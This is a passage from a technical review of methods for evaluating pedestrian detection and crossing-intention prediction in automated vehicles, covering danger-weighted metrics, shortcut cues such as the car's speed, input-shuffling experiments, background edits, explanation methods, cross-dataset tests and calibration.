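Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the measure on 159 crash scenes from DeepAccident, a data set made for accident prediction. In one scene, the system missed a vehicle approaching from the left. As the vehicle came closer, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenes, F1 averaged 0.97, the object score 0.70, and the older measure by Volk and colleagues 0.51. The team generated the detections with statistical sensor models set up to produce dangerous misses, so these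 are not results from a real detector.

The verbal labels also changed between the two measures. A score of 0.5 was "good" on the older scale and is "bad" on the newer one, although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

### How far an error changes the car's plan

Another approach leaves the weighting to the software that plans the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds. They run it twice on each test scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability for every square of a grid around the car. Their score, planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the differences over all squares x and time steps t:

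PKL = Σ p_t(x) ln[p_t(x)/q_t(x)]

Here p is the probability with the true objects and q the probability with the detected ones. Identical plans give zero.

Suppose a planner that is given the true objects assigns a probability of 90 per cent to stopping and 10 per cent to driving on. If the detector misses the person in the lane and the probabilities reverse, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector misses the person on the far pavement and the probabilities become 88 and 12 per cent, the divergence is 0.002.

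PKL has no rule about distance or speed, but it rose more when the team removed vehicles that were close or fast. The team also asked online workers to judge 75 scenes in which PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score ranked the danger of errors differently. The workers' judgements matched PKL in 79 per cent of 730 answers, though some of their comments suggest they had misunderstood the task. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) instead uses the planner to adjust the matching threshold for each road user according to how strongly they affect the planned path.

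However, a small change of plan can be more dangerous than a large one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that is not there, and another that barely changes its path but hits a real cone. The paper's score, TIP, uses the planner's ratings of the possible actions. Suppose the planner deducts 10 points for hitting a cone and 5 for braking hard. The cone stands beside the car's path, so driving on is rated 5 points better than braking. If the detector places the cone in the path, driving on is rated 5 points worse. The error has shifted the comparison by 10 points, and TIP is the largest such shift against the best action.

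Li and Yang also show how much the result depends on the brakes. They simulated a car at 14 m/s that failed to detect a stationary obstacle at various distances. PKL and a distance-weighted score both rated the closest miss as the worst. For a car that limits its braking to 4 m/s² and needs about 30 metres to stop, TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if it had detected it. That reasoning is questionable if the obstacle is a person, because braking from 20 metres away would still cut the impact speed from 50 to about 32 km/h, which can decide whether the person survives.

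Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP and PKL differed, and they agreed with TIP in 61 per cent of cases. Li and Yang warn that scores of this kind are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A supplier that ranks detectors using one planner therefore cannot assume that the ranking will hold in a car that uses another.

### Misses in a row and late detection

Recall over single frames does not depend on the order of the misses. If a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames at 30 frames a second and the detector misses ten of them, recall is 90 per cent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. The tracker can usually bridge a gap of one frame, but it may drop the pedestrian after ten misses in a row. Ten frames last a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

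The car may also wait for several detections before it reacts. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested driving software in simulation. The software's planner receives only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. If every miss broke the track under such a rule, ten misses in a row would hide a pedestrian from the planner for 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds. Ten scattered misses would hide the pedestrian for 40 frames in total, but only four at a time. A test report should therefore give both the longest gap and the total, measured after tracking.

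Delay needs a starting point and an end point. Volk and colleagues start the clock when an object enters the safety-critical area and stop it when the system perceives the object. Their score multiplies by a time factor

f = 1 − (t − 0.1)/(t_b − 0.1)

where t is the delay averaged over the objects, with longer-than-average delays counted double, and t_b is the time the car needs to brake to a standstill. The factor is 1 for delays up to 0.1 seconds and 0 for delays beyond t_b. At 50 km/h with braking at 7 m/s², t_b is 2.0 seconds, and a delay of half a second gives a factor of 0.79. EPSM has no separate time factor, because Gamerdinger and colleagues considered delay and collision too closely correlated to count both.

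Measuring detection delay only up to the first detection can be misleading. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) show a real pedestrian whom the detector first found 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost again about a quarter of a second later. Measuring up to the first of, say, four consecutive detections that reach the planner would exclude such a brief detection. The tester can then report the median delay, the longest delays and the share of pedestrians the system never detected stably.

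Lyssenko and colleagues designed their measure, c-flow, to flag people whom the detector has lost. It uses optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel from one image to the next. The program takes the median sideways flow inside the person's box in each recent frame, fits a straight line through these values and adds up the deviations into an error ε. (The deviations must count by size, because their signed sum around a fitted line is zero.) With Δd as the latest change in the box's diagonal, and both values normalised,

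c-flow = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δd/ε))

When there is no current box, the program extrapolates one from earlier detections. A sudden jump in the flow is meant to push the score towards 0, which indicates that the missing detection is an error.

The team tested c-flow on 142 pedestrian tracks from the Argoverse data set. With labelled boxes for missed people and a threshold of 0.3, c-flow flagged at least 94 per cent of the misses and at most 2 per cent of the correct detections among pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision. With extrapolated boxes, it flagged about 97 per cent of the misses that it had flagged with labelled ones. But extrapolation needs at least two earlier detections, so it cannot help with someone the detector has always missed. C-flow also does not measure danger, so the team had to select the critical pedestrians separately by time to collision.

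### Whether the scores predict collisions

A danger-weighted score is useful for approval only if cars with better scores hit fewer people. Two studies have compared scores with collisions in simulators. The table shows how strongly the two correlate, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed.

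| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision weighted by closeness | 0.955 | – |
| Average change in planned path | 0.77 | – |
| Change in end point of planned path | 0.65 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |

Schreier and colleagues put 16 laser-based detectors into the same driving software and ran each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Ordinary average precision already predicted collisions well, and weighting it by closeness improved the prediction. With only 16 detectors, the margins of error on the correlations are wide, roughly 0.74 to 0.97 for ordinary average precision and 0.87 to 0.98 for the weighted version. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, and large differences in quality make a high correlation easier to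 get.

The planner-based scores did worst in that study, which is evidence against relying on them alone. The evidence against PKL and TIP is weaker, because the team measured simple distances between planned paths and used only one planner.

NDS-USC, developed by the team behind *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, also checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it is. The high correlation comes from the team's own earlier simulations. Liao and colleagues also report that training a driving model with a related danger-weighted measure cut its collision rate by nearly 30 per cent, which suggests that the weighting is useful.

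Even in simulation, collisions that better detection could prevent are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counted two in 465 runs for its own method and between five and eight for the alternatives, and it claims a result only about braking behaviour, not about driving safety. Crashes on real roads are rarer still, and none of these papers compares its score with them. An approver therefore cannot convert a better danger-weighted score into a number of collisions avoided.

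## Experiments on which cues the system uses

A model can give the right answer for a reason that will not hold on the road. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's PIE test, most of the crossing windows were recorded from a stationary car. The rule "if the car is standing still, the person will cross" uses no information about the pedestrian, yet it would have a recall of 63 per cent, a precision of 79 per cent and an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for PedFormer.

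Benchmark scores and danger-weighted scores only measure how well answers match labels, so they cannot distinguish such a rule from a model that bases its answers on the person. To find out which cues a model depends on, researchers usually change its inputs and measure how its answers change.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the test data but not reliably on the road. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the position instead of the shape, so it sorted new pictures of the same kind correctly but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other corners.

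A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray images did surprisingly badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training set cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue the model relies on accompanies the right answer in both. PIE's training and test clips come from one city and the same kind of driving. If the driver slows down before nine out of ten crossings in the training clips, roughly the same will be true in the test clips, and a model that relies on the slowing can score as well as one that judges the pedestrian. Adding more clips of the same kind does not help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large data sets usually contain many such cues.

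*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes between shortcuts that come from the world and shortcuts that come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds are on water more often than landbirds are, so a bird classifier can learn to use the background even from photographs collected without bias. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, the link between the signature and waterbirds exists only in the data set. The link between a slowing car and pedestrians comes mainly from the world, since drivers slow down for pedestrians, and more recordings of human drivers would contain the same link.

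The survey also explains why models learn shortcuts when better cues are available. Training rewards right answers however the model reaches them, and the shortcut is often simpler or less noisy than the intended cue. In crossing prediction, the car's speed is a single, accurately measured number, while posture must be estimated from an image in which the person may be less than 80 pixels tall.

### Training without an input

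The simplest experiment is to train a model with fewer inputs. If the score hardly drops, the model did not need the missing inputs to get that score.

In *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021), Achaji, Moreau and colleagues tested models that receive only the corner coordinates of the pedestrian's box over half a second, without images, posture or car speed. On PIE, under the 2021 protocol, three versions had accuracies of 88, 88 and 91 per cent. The best had an AUC of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for PCPA with all its inputs.

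A box does not show a person's face or limbs, so these models cannot use gaze, and they can use posture only where it changes the shape of the box. They still did better than models that receive images and posture. A high PIE score is therefore no evidence that a model uses gaze or posture. It does not rule this out either, because a model that receives images may use these cues for some pedestrians without raising its average score much.

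The team also tested whether people can do the task. Twenty-six staff and students of a French research laboratory watched a black rectangle move on a white background for half a second and said whether the pedestrian it represented would cross 1.5 seconds later. On average they were right 70 per cent of the time, and the best participant was right 88 per cent of the time. Half of the 44 test clips showed crossings, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The participants reported using the rectangle's speed and direction and the changes in its shape and size.

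However, a box also carries information about the car. A person's height in the image is inversely proportional to their distance from the camera. If a car 30 metres from a standing person approaches at 10 m/s, it covers 5 metres in half a second and the box grows by 20 per cent. If the car has slowed to 5 m/s, the box grows by 9 per cent, and if the car is standing still, the box does not grow. A model that receives only boxes can therefore detect whether the driver has slowed down.

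Achaji and colleagues asked whether PIE might be biased in favour of their models. To check, they generated a data set of about 55,000 pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and reached 90 per cent accuracy with bounding boxes alone. This result is weak evidence about real people, because a program decides when simulated pedestrians cross.

When a model is retrained without an input, a drop in its score can mean that the input mattered or only that the remaining model trained badly. In the same paper, PCPA's accuracy fell to 48 per cent and its AUC to 0.42, worse than guessing, after training on boxes alone. A different architecture reached 91 per cent with the same input, so PCPA's result alone would have greatly understated how useful boxes are. The retrained model also differs from the one that will go into the car, and it may use cues that the original did not.

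Switching off an input in a trained model avoids retraining, but it can disturb what the later layers learned about combinations of inputs, because they were trained with a signal from every input. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for shuffling inputs instead.

### Shuffling an input

In a shuffling experiment, the tester keeps the finished model and the labels and exchanges one input at random between clips. A clip of a woman waiting at the kerb might keep its images and boxes but receive the car speed from a different clip. All values remain realistic in themselves, but the shuffled input no longer belongs to the case. The importance of the input is the average loss in the score M over N shuffles:

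importance = (1/N) Σ (M_original − M_shuffled)

Azarmi and colleagues applied this to five models of different designs: SingleRNN, SFRNN, PCPA, CAPformer and VMIGI. All five use the pedestrian's box, an image of the person with some surroundings, an estimate of body posture and the car's speed. The team used the 892 PIE clips from the test and validation sets, in which 258 people cross and 634 do not. The models received half a second of video and predicted whether the person would be crossing half a second later, a shorter gap than in the 2021 protocol.

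Shuffling across all clips can combine a speed from a main road with a person at a red light. So the team also sorted the clips into 16 overlapping groups by type of road, traffic light, crosswalk, distance and the car's motion, and shuffled within each group.

| Shuffled input | Average loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian's box | 9.1 |
| Car's speed | 5.1 |
| Image around the person | 4.7 |
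| Body posture | 1.3 |

The pattern was similar for all five models, which suggests that it comes more from the data and the task than from any one design. The low value for posture contradicts several earlier papers that had called it very important. Posture may still be a good cue for a driver. The models get posture from a separate program that makes errors when the person is far away or partly hidden, whereas PIE's boxes are accurate labels made by people. A car would have to use boxes from its own detector, which might be less useful on the road.

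These losses are hard to interpret as shares of a total. If two inputs carry the same information, a model can use one when the tester shuffles the other, so both seem less important than they are. Since the boxes reveal part of the car's motion, the 5.1 points for speed probably understate how much the models depend on it. Shuffling can also exaggerate an input's importance, because it creates impossible cases, such as a box that grows quickly in front of a parked car. A model may fail on these because it was never trained on such inputs.

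Sorting the clips into groups can also hide a shortcut. In the group where the car is stationary, every speed is zero, so shuffling the speeds within that group changes nothing and speed gets an importance of zero. The model may still be predicting a crossing because the speed is zero.

### Crossings in front of an accelerating car

Azarmi and colleagues also looked at combinations of conditions in which a miss would be especially dangerous. Every pedestrian in these cases crossed, so accuracy equals recall.

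| People who crossed | Clips | SingleRNN | SFRNN | PCPA | CAPformer | VMIGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the car accelerated | 17 | 12% | 12% | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Close to the car, between junctions | 6 | 17% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| While the car had a green light | 28 | 21% | 29% | 39% | 46% | 43% |
| Between junctions, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 25% | 25% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
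| Published accuracy on PIE | – | 81% | 82% | 87% | 88% | 92% |

When the car was accelerating, the models caught between two and seven of the 17 people. (The paper's F1 of 0.45 for SFRNN in this group must be an error, because a recall of 12 per cent gives an F1 of at most 0.21, even with no false alarms.) The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but no model caught more than half of the people in any of the four groups.

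The published accuracies in the last row include many people who did not cross, so recall is a fairer comparison. If 28 per cent of the cases are crossings, as in the usual PIE test, the published accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 60 per cent for SingleRNN and 78 per cent for PCPA. In front of an accelerating car, recall fell to 12 per cent for SingleRNN and 41 per cent for PCPA, even though the models had to predict only half a second ahead.

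The car accelerates in 216 clips, and only the 17 people in the table (8 per cent) crossed. A model that always answered "not crossing" when the car accelerated would be right in 92 per cent of these clips but would miss all 17 people who crossed. Training for average accuracy pushes a model towards this answer.

In the 28 clips where the car had a green light, it was turning left or right, and the pedestrian was crossing the road it was turning into, lawfully or at least predictably. Azarmi and colleagues suggest that the car's heading might help the models in these cases. PIE contains the heading, so researchers could test this.

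### The driver's judgement in the speed signal

Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the car's speed alone, and it had an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. PCPA with all its inputs did only slightly better, and SingleRNN and SFRNN did worse. *IntFormer* (2021) had already found speed to be the most important input on PIE and suggested that the crossing cases in that dataset may be too similar.

The speed-only model is useless in a car because it gives everyone in view the same score, so it cannot distinguish a person about to step out from someone beside them waiting for a bus. Its AUC is high because the metric compares scores across clips, and the car's speed differed between clips.

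The car's speed is informative because a human was driving. The driver saw the pedestrian, decided to let them cross and eased off the accelerator before the model's half-second of video began, so the speed already reflects that decision. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that such a model seems to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's, a point they credit to *CAPformer* (Lorenzo, Parra Alonso and colleagues, 2021).

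One experiment kept the pedestrians in each clip the same and changed only the driver's recorded behaviour, by exchanging car speeds between groups of clips. When clips in which the driver slowed for someone who crossed were given speeds from clips with a constant speed, AUC fell by 12.8 per cent and F1 by 9.7 per cent. When clips in which nobody crossed and the car kept its speed were given speeds from slowing cars, AUC fell by 7.8 per cent and F1 by 10.3 per cent.

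Speed is only partly a shortcut, though. People at the kerb judge how fast a car is coming and wait if the gap is too short, so a model that used speed only to predict this judgement would be using a sound cue. In a recording, however, the car's speed also depends on the driver's reasons for slowing, and a model trained on recordings cannot separate those reasons from the speed's effect on the pedestrian.

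In a car with a human driver, emergency braking is most needed when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian. The driver has usually not slowed down in that case, so whether the driver is slowing down is least reliable as a cue in these situations.

### When the car acts on the prediction

In a driverless car, the speed depends on the model's earlier predictions. The planner slows the car when the crossing score is high, and the lower speed then becomes an input to the model.

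A hypothetical model computes its score by adding x, which depends on the pedestrian, to a second number, which is 0.3 if the car is slowing and 0 if it is not. The car brakes whenever the score is above 0.5. If x is 0.4, a car that is keeping its speed gets a score of 0.4 and continues at that speed, but if it is already slowing for a speed bump, it gets a score of 0.7 and continues braking. For any x between 0.2 and 0.5, the car keeps its speed or keeps braking depending on which it was already doing, even though the pedestrian behaves the same way in both cases.

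In a recorded test, the human driver slows the car, which raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7. If the person then crosses, this counts as a correct prediction. On the road, no human driver slows the car first, so the score stays at 0.4 until the person gives a clearer sign, such as stepping off the kerb. Recall measured on recordings is therefore too high, and the system misses people who show moderate signs of crossing, for whom an early prediction would be most useful.

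A false alarm can sustain itself in the same way. The car slows for someone who only wants to wait, the slowing raises the score, and the car stops. The person may then cross because the car has stopped, which makes the prediction seem right.

The experiment with exchanged speeds comes close to this situation, because it combines a clip of someone who crossed with the speed of a car that did not slow. This resembles the input a driverless car would receive before it reacted. But the bounding boxes still came from a slowing car, so performance could drop further on the road. A better test would let the model control a car in a simulator where simulated pedestrians respond to the car, though the result would depend on how realistic those pedestrians are.

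### Rate of change of distance as a substitute

Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes:

Δ = (d_start − d_end)/n

Here d is the distance and n is the number of frames between the two measurements. PIE does not record distances, so the team estimated them from the camera images. They retrained three of the models with n set to 5, 10 and 15 frames, and accuracy was highest at 15. At that setting, PCPA had an accuracy of 84 per cent, an AUC of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.76, slightly below its published scores with the speed input.

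The retrained models were less sensitive to exchanged values. For people who crossed in front of a slowing car, AUC fell by 6.9 per cent, compared with 12.8 before retraining, and F1 fell by 6.1 per cent, compared with 9.7. For people who did not cross, AUC fell by 4.8 per cent, compared with 7.8, and F1 by 8.3 per cent, compared with 10.3.

The substitute still contains most of the original cue. The distance to a person standing straight ahead shrinks at exactly the speed of the car, and shrinks more slowly when the driver slows down. The new input differs from the speed mainly when the pedestrian is walking or is well to the side. The lower sensitivity may also be a less welcome effect of noise, since distances estimated from one camera are noisy and models usually depend less on noisy inputs.

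### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most newer models still take the car's speed as an input. TrajFusionNet, the 2025 model by Landry and Akhloufi, also predicts the car's future speed. In a recording, this amounts to predicting whether the human driver will give way, but in a driverless car the planner sets that speed.

TrajFusionNet+, the successor that Landry and Akhloufi presented in September 2026, also uses speed. JAAD labels the car's speed in words, which the model receives as numbers: 0 for stopped, 1 for decelerating, 2 for moving slow, 3 for moving fast and 4 for accelerating. This order puts a braking car next to a stationary one, so it roughly follows how likely the driver is to be giving way.

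*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) explains that the car's deceleration may be a cue that the driver is yielding and the pedestrian has an opportunity to cross. *ACIT* (2025) uses the car's speed along with optical flow over the whole image. The optical flow also reflects how the car is moving, so removing the speed input from that model would not remove the cue.

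A vision-language model that is told the car is slowing can use the driver's judgement, just as a model that receives speed as a number can. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) tested four vision-language models and included changes in the vehicle's speed in their written instructions.

No published study seems to have repeated the shuffling experiment on these newer models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement on PIE since 2021 comes from better judgement of pedestrians and how much from better use of the car's motion. Any team with a trained model could easily run the experiment, since it needs no new data or retraining.

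### Changing the background

Another method is to edit the image without changing the correct answer. This works well for detection, because replacing the background leaves the person in the image. If the detector misses them after the edit, it was depending on the background.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on objects moved out of their original surroundings. They cut single objects out of 1,079 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and placed them in front of scenes that contained no other detectable objects. The 30 kinds of object included vehicles, animals and furniture. Misses rose by 90 per cent for the least affected detector and by 227 per cent for the most affected. A detector that missed 10 objects out of 100 in their original surroundings would therefore miss 19 to 33 in the new ones. False alarms fell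 by 33 to 61 per cent.

Misses doubled or tripled, but average precision changed much less, staying at 78 to 93 per cent of its original value. An approver who saw only average precision would not notice the increase in misses.

The team also measured how well each object fits each type of scene, using

fit = log[P(o,s)/(P(o)P(s))] / (−log P(o,s))

where P(o) and P(s) are the shares of images that contain the object and show the scene, and P(o,s) is the share with both. The value is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would produce, and it approaches 1 if they always occur together. A pizza has a fit of 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

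In the fifth of cases with the poorest fit, the share of objects for which a detector produced a suitable box at any confidence fell by 22.5 per cent. Where a box remained, its confidence fell by only about 3 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the misses, because in many cases the detector produces no suitable box, which would also leave a car's tracker without a box to use.

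Editing can leave traces, such as unnatural edges or light from the wrong direction, that may cause a detector to fail. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried several ways of blending the object into the scene and found the same pattern. They also sorted unedited photographs by how well the object fit the scene. Objects that fit least well were missed 29 to 66 per cent more often than those in the middle group. This comparison avoids editing, but objects in unusual places may also be smaller or stand at odd angles.

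Detectors also did somewhat worse on the objects that best fitted their scenes than on the middle group, in both edited and unedited photographs. The team thinks detectors learn narrow ranges of light, size and position for objects in familiar scenes. This would matter for detecting pedestrians, who mostly appear on streets, though the main experiment was not about people.

There is less evidence on the detection of people. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) located the internal signals that correspond to things such as surfboards, skis and stop signs in a detector trained on COCO. In the examples shown, these signals contributed to the detection of a person. This shows that the detector can use a stop sign as support for finding a person, but the paper did not measure how many people the detector would miss if the stop sign were absent.

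Training can reduce this dependence. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 edited images to one detector's training data, an increase of around 9 per cent. The detector then missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of edit. Testers can make similar changes to real objects on a track, for example by dressing a dummy in different clothes.

Editing is much harder to use for crossing prediction, because changing the image may also change the correct label. Suppose a tester turns a pedestrian's head towards the car in all 16 frames. A real person who had noticed the car might have waited, so the label "crossing" might no longer be correct. The tester can safely change only things that should not influence the person, such as a shop front or the colour of a coat. If the tester changes gaze, posture or the car's speed, which matter most here, the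 correct label for the edited clip is unknown.

### Heat maps and attention weights

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. They are the most popular way to show what a model uses, probably because viewing them takes no expertise. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, calculates how much small changes in the model's internal signals at each location would affect the output. D-RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the detection changes.

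Zhao and Chan (2023) show in *ODAM* that Grad-CAM and D-RISE both have problems when the task is detection. Grad-CAM marks all the people in the picture, even when it is used to explain why the detector found one particular person. D-RISE produces noisy maps that depend on the size of the covering patches, and it takes about three minutes per image with 5,000 patterns. Zhao and Chan's own method makes a separate map for each detection in about two milliseconds. Its maps can still spread to neighbouring people in a crowd, and Zhao and Chan had to change the detector's training to reduce this.

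Even an accurate map shows only where in the image the influence comes from. If the map marks a pedestrian's head, the model may be using gaze direction, the height of the head above the ground or the contrast between hair and sky. A tester who expects gaze to matter will easily take the map as confirmation. The map also covers only the image, so it cannot show the influence of other inputs, such as the car's speed.

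Attention weights also give incomplete evidence of which cues a model uses. Many recent models calculate these weights to determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, and their developers present them as explanations. Yao and colleagues built a model that weighs the traffic objects around a pedestrian, such as other road users, traffic lights and crosswalks. It weighs each object against others of the same type, for instance one nearby car against another. The ego vehicle's speed and acceleration enter the model without a weight, because there is only one ego vehicle. The weights therefore cannot show whether the model depends on the driver's behaviour.

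The model by Ashayer and colleagues divides its inputs into four groups: the pedestrian's attention, positions, the traffic situation, and interactions. Heat maps show how the weights shift between the groups when a case is ambiguous. But the interaction group consists of products of values from the other three, such as hesitation multiplied by the slowing of a vehicle, so a high weight for that group could come from the pedestrian, the vehicle or both. Azarmi and colleagues add that attention becomes hard to interpret in models with many layers, because later layers mix the information again.

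A heat map or a set of weights is most useful for suggesting an experiment. If the map marks a parked van behind the pedestrian, the tester can remove the van and check whether the system's answer changes.

### Written reasons from vision-language models

Some newer systems write out reasons for their predictions. In *VLM-VPI*, one model interprets the camera image, and a second model weighs that evidence against data on the pedestrian's movement, then produces a chain of reasons and a judgement on whether the pedestrian will yield. The paper presents six cases and reports that the system gives measured movement more weight than a single image, which may mislead.

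A model's written explanation is easier to check than a heat map because it names particular cues. A safety engineer can see at once if it mentions a phone that the person is not holding. But an explanation that describes the scene correctly may still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. The model might have reached the same answer without the phone and then produced a plausible reason, since its training included many explanations written by people.

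A tester can again change the cue to find out whether a stated reason influenced the answer. If the text gives the phone as the reason, the tester can remove the phone from the description that reaches the second model and run that model again. If the answer stays the same in most such cases, the stated reason had little influence on it. The tester should also change cues that the text does not mention, above all the car's speed. If the answer then changes but the reasons still refer only to the pedestrian, the explanation omits an important cue.

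No published study seems to have done this for crossing prediction. Until one does, the written reasons can help find errors in individual cases, but they are not evidence of which cues the system depends on.

### When a contextual cue is acceptable

People also use context. A driver expects pedestrians near a school and looks for them there. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but missing context affects their judgement much less than it affects a model's.

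Engineers have also deliberately given detectors context, meaning information from around the person, such as the rule that people stand on the ground. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) compared older detectors with and without it. On the Caltech data set, context lowered the miss rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of water behind a bird, which is a shortcut for identifying the type of bird but a valid cue for identifying its habitat. For a car, a contextual cue is acceptable if the reason it correlates with the right answer will still hold when the system is driving, and if the system still detects people when the cue is missing or misleading.

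A zebra crossing meets the first condition, because people's reasons for crossing there don't depend on who is driving. Checking the second condition requires a separate test on people who cross elsewhere. The five models would fail it, since they caught only two or three out of eight people in the group between junctions, with no zebra crossing and the car at constant speed. A human driver's braking fails the first condition in a driverless car, because there is no driver to notice the pedestrian and slow down.

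Designers can also limit how a cue affects the model's predictions. A zebra crossing could raise the score for how likely a person is to cross, while the lack of one would not lower the score of someone walking towards the road. This would cause more false alarms on streets where few people cross, but an unusual location could no longer lead the model to predict that someone won't cross.

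## Tests on data from other places and cameras

A cross-dataset test can expose a shortcut. Researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another, keeping the task, inputs, video length and time to event the same. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a lower score came from the new data or from a different task.

### Eleven models on PIE and JAAD

In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues ran this test on eleven models. Two, VGG16 and ResNet50, use only the last frame. ConvLSTM, C3D and I3D are general video networks. The other six, including PCPA and SingleRNN, were designed for pedestrians and combine posture and position, in most cases with images.

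The team treated PIE, full JAAD and JAAD's behavioural subset as three datasets. They followed the 2021 protocol, except that they left out the car's speed because only PIE records it as a number. This also removed the most direct sign that the driver was braking.

Every model performed worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round. Some did worse than guessing "crossing" at random, as often as crossings occur in the data. On PIE, such guessing would have an F1 of about 0.28, because its precision and recall both equal the share of people who cross.

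Gesnouin and colleagues published the individual transfer scores only as a chart. Their table instead gives results for averaged predictions. For each design, they trained one model on each of the three collections, averaged the three models' outputs for every test case and scored the average. These are some of the AUC values.

| Model | PIE | Behavioural subset | Full JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (one frame) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
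| C3D (general video) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| I3D (general video) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| PCPA | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SingleRNN | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| TrouSPI-net | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each score averages three models, one of which was trained on the same collection as the test set, so a car would probably do worse in an entirely new place. PCPA's AUC on PIE was 0.86 in the original benchmark and is 0.69 here, but part of that fall comes from removing speed as an input. I3D allows a cleaner comparison because the team also ran the standard test on it without speed. Its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on PIE and from 0.76 to 0.73 on full JAAD. On the behavioural subset it rose from 0.56 to 0.62, probably because one of the models was trained on full JAAD, which includes the same kind of people and many others.

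The models' ranking depends heavily on the test set. VGG16 has the highest AUC of the eleven models on the full JAAD dataset but performs close to chance on PIE. When the researchers ranked the models over all combinations of training and test sets, no model was clearly best, and I3D and C3D did about as well as models designed for pedestrians. They concluded that small gains on a single benchmark may be noise.

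A model can score lower on a different dataset even when the place is the same. Models trained on JAAD's behavioural subset did badly on full JAAD, which uses the same recordings but differs in which people the annotators included. PIE and JAAD also differ in which people were included, and in the pedestrians' size and position in the image, the light, and how often something hides them. A test across the two datasets changes all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

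### Confidence and calibration

A planner needs the probability that a person will cross, not just a yes or no. Suppose that failing to slow down for someone who crosses is 20 times as bad as slowing down for someone who does not. The car should then slow down whenever the probability of crossing is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the model outputs 3 per cent for a group of people of whom 10 per cent cross, the car drives on when it should slow down.

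Calibration can fail in a new place even if pedestrians behave the same way there. A model might be well calibrated on 1,000 people, half of whom cross, and give a score of 0.8 to 80 of those who cross and 20 of those who do not. On a street where only 100 of 1,000 people cross, the same model would give that score to 16 people who cross and 36 who do not, so a score of 0.8 would correspond to a 31 per cent probability of crossing. The share of people who cross varies by a similar amount across the three collections, from 19 per cent in full JAAD to 62 per cent in the behavioural subset.

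To measure calibration, Gesnouin and colleagues sorted the predictions into groups by confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. For each group m they compared the average confidence with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) |right_m − confidence_m|

MCE = max |right_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in the group and n is the total number of predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. A hypothetical test with 100 predictions shows the difference.

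| Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
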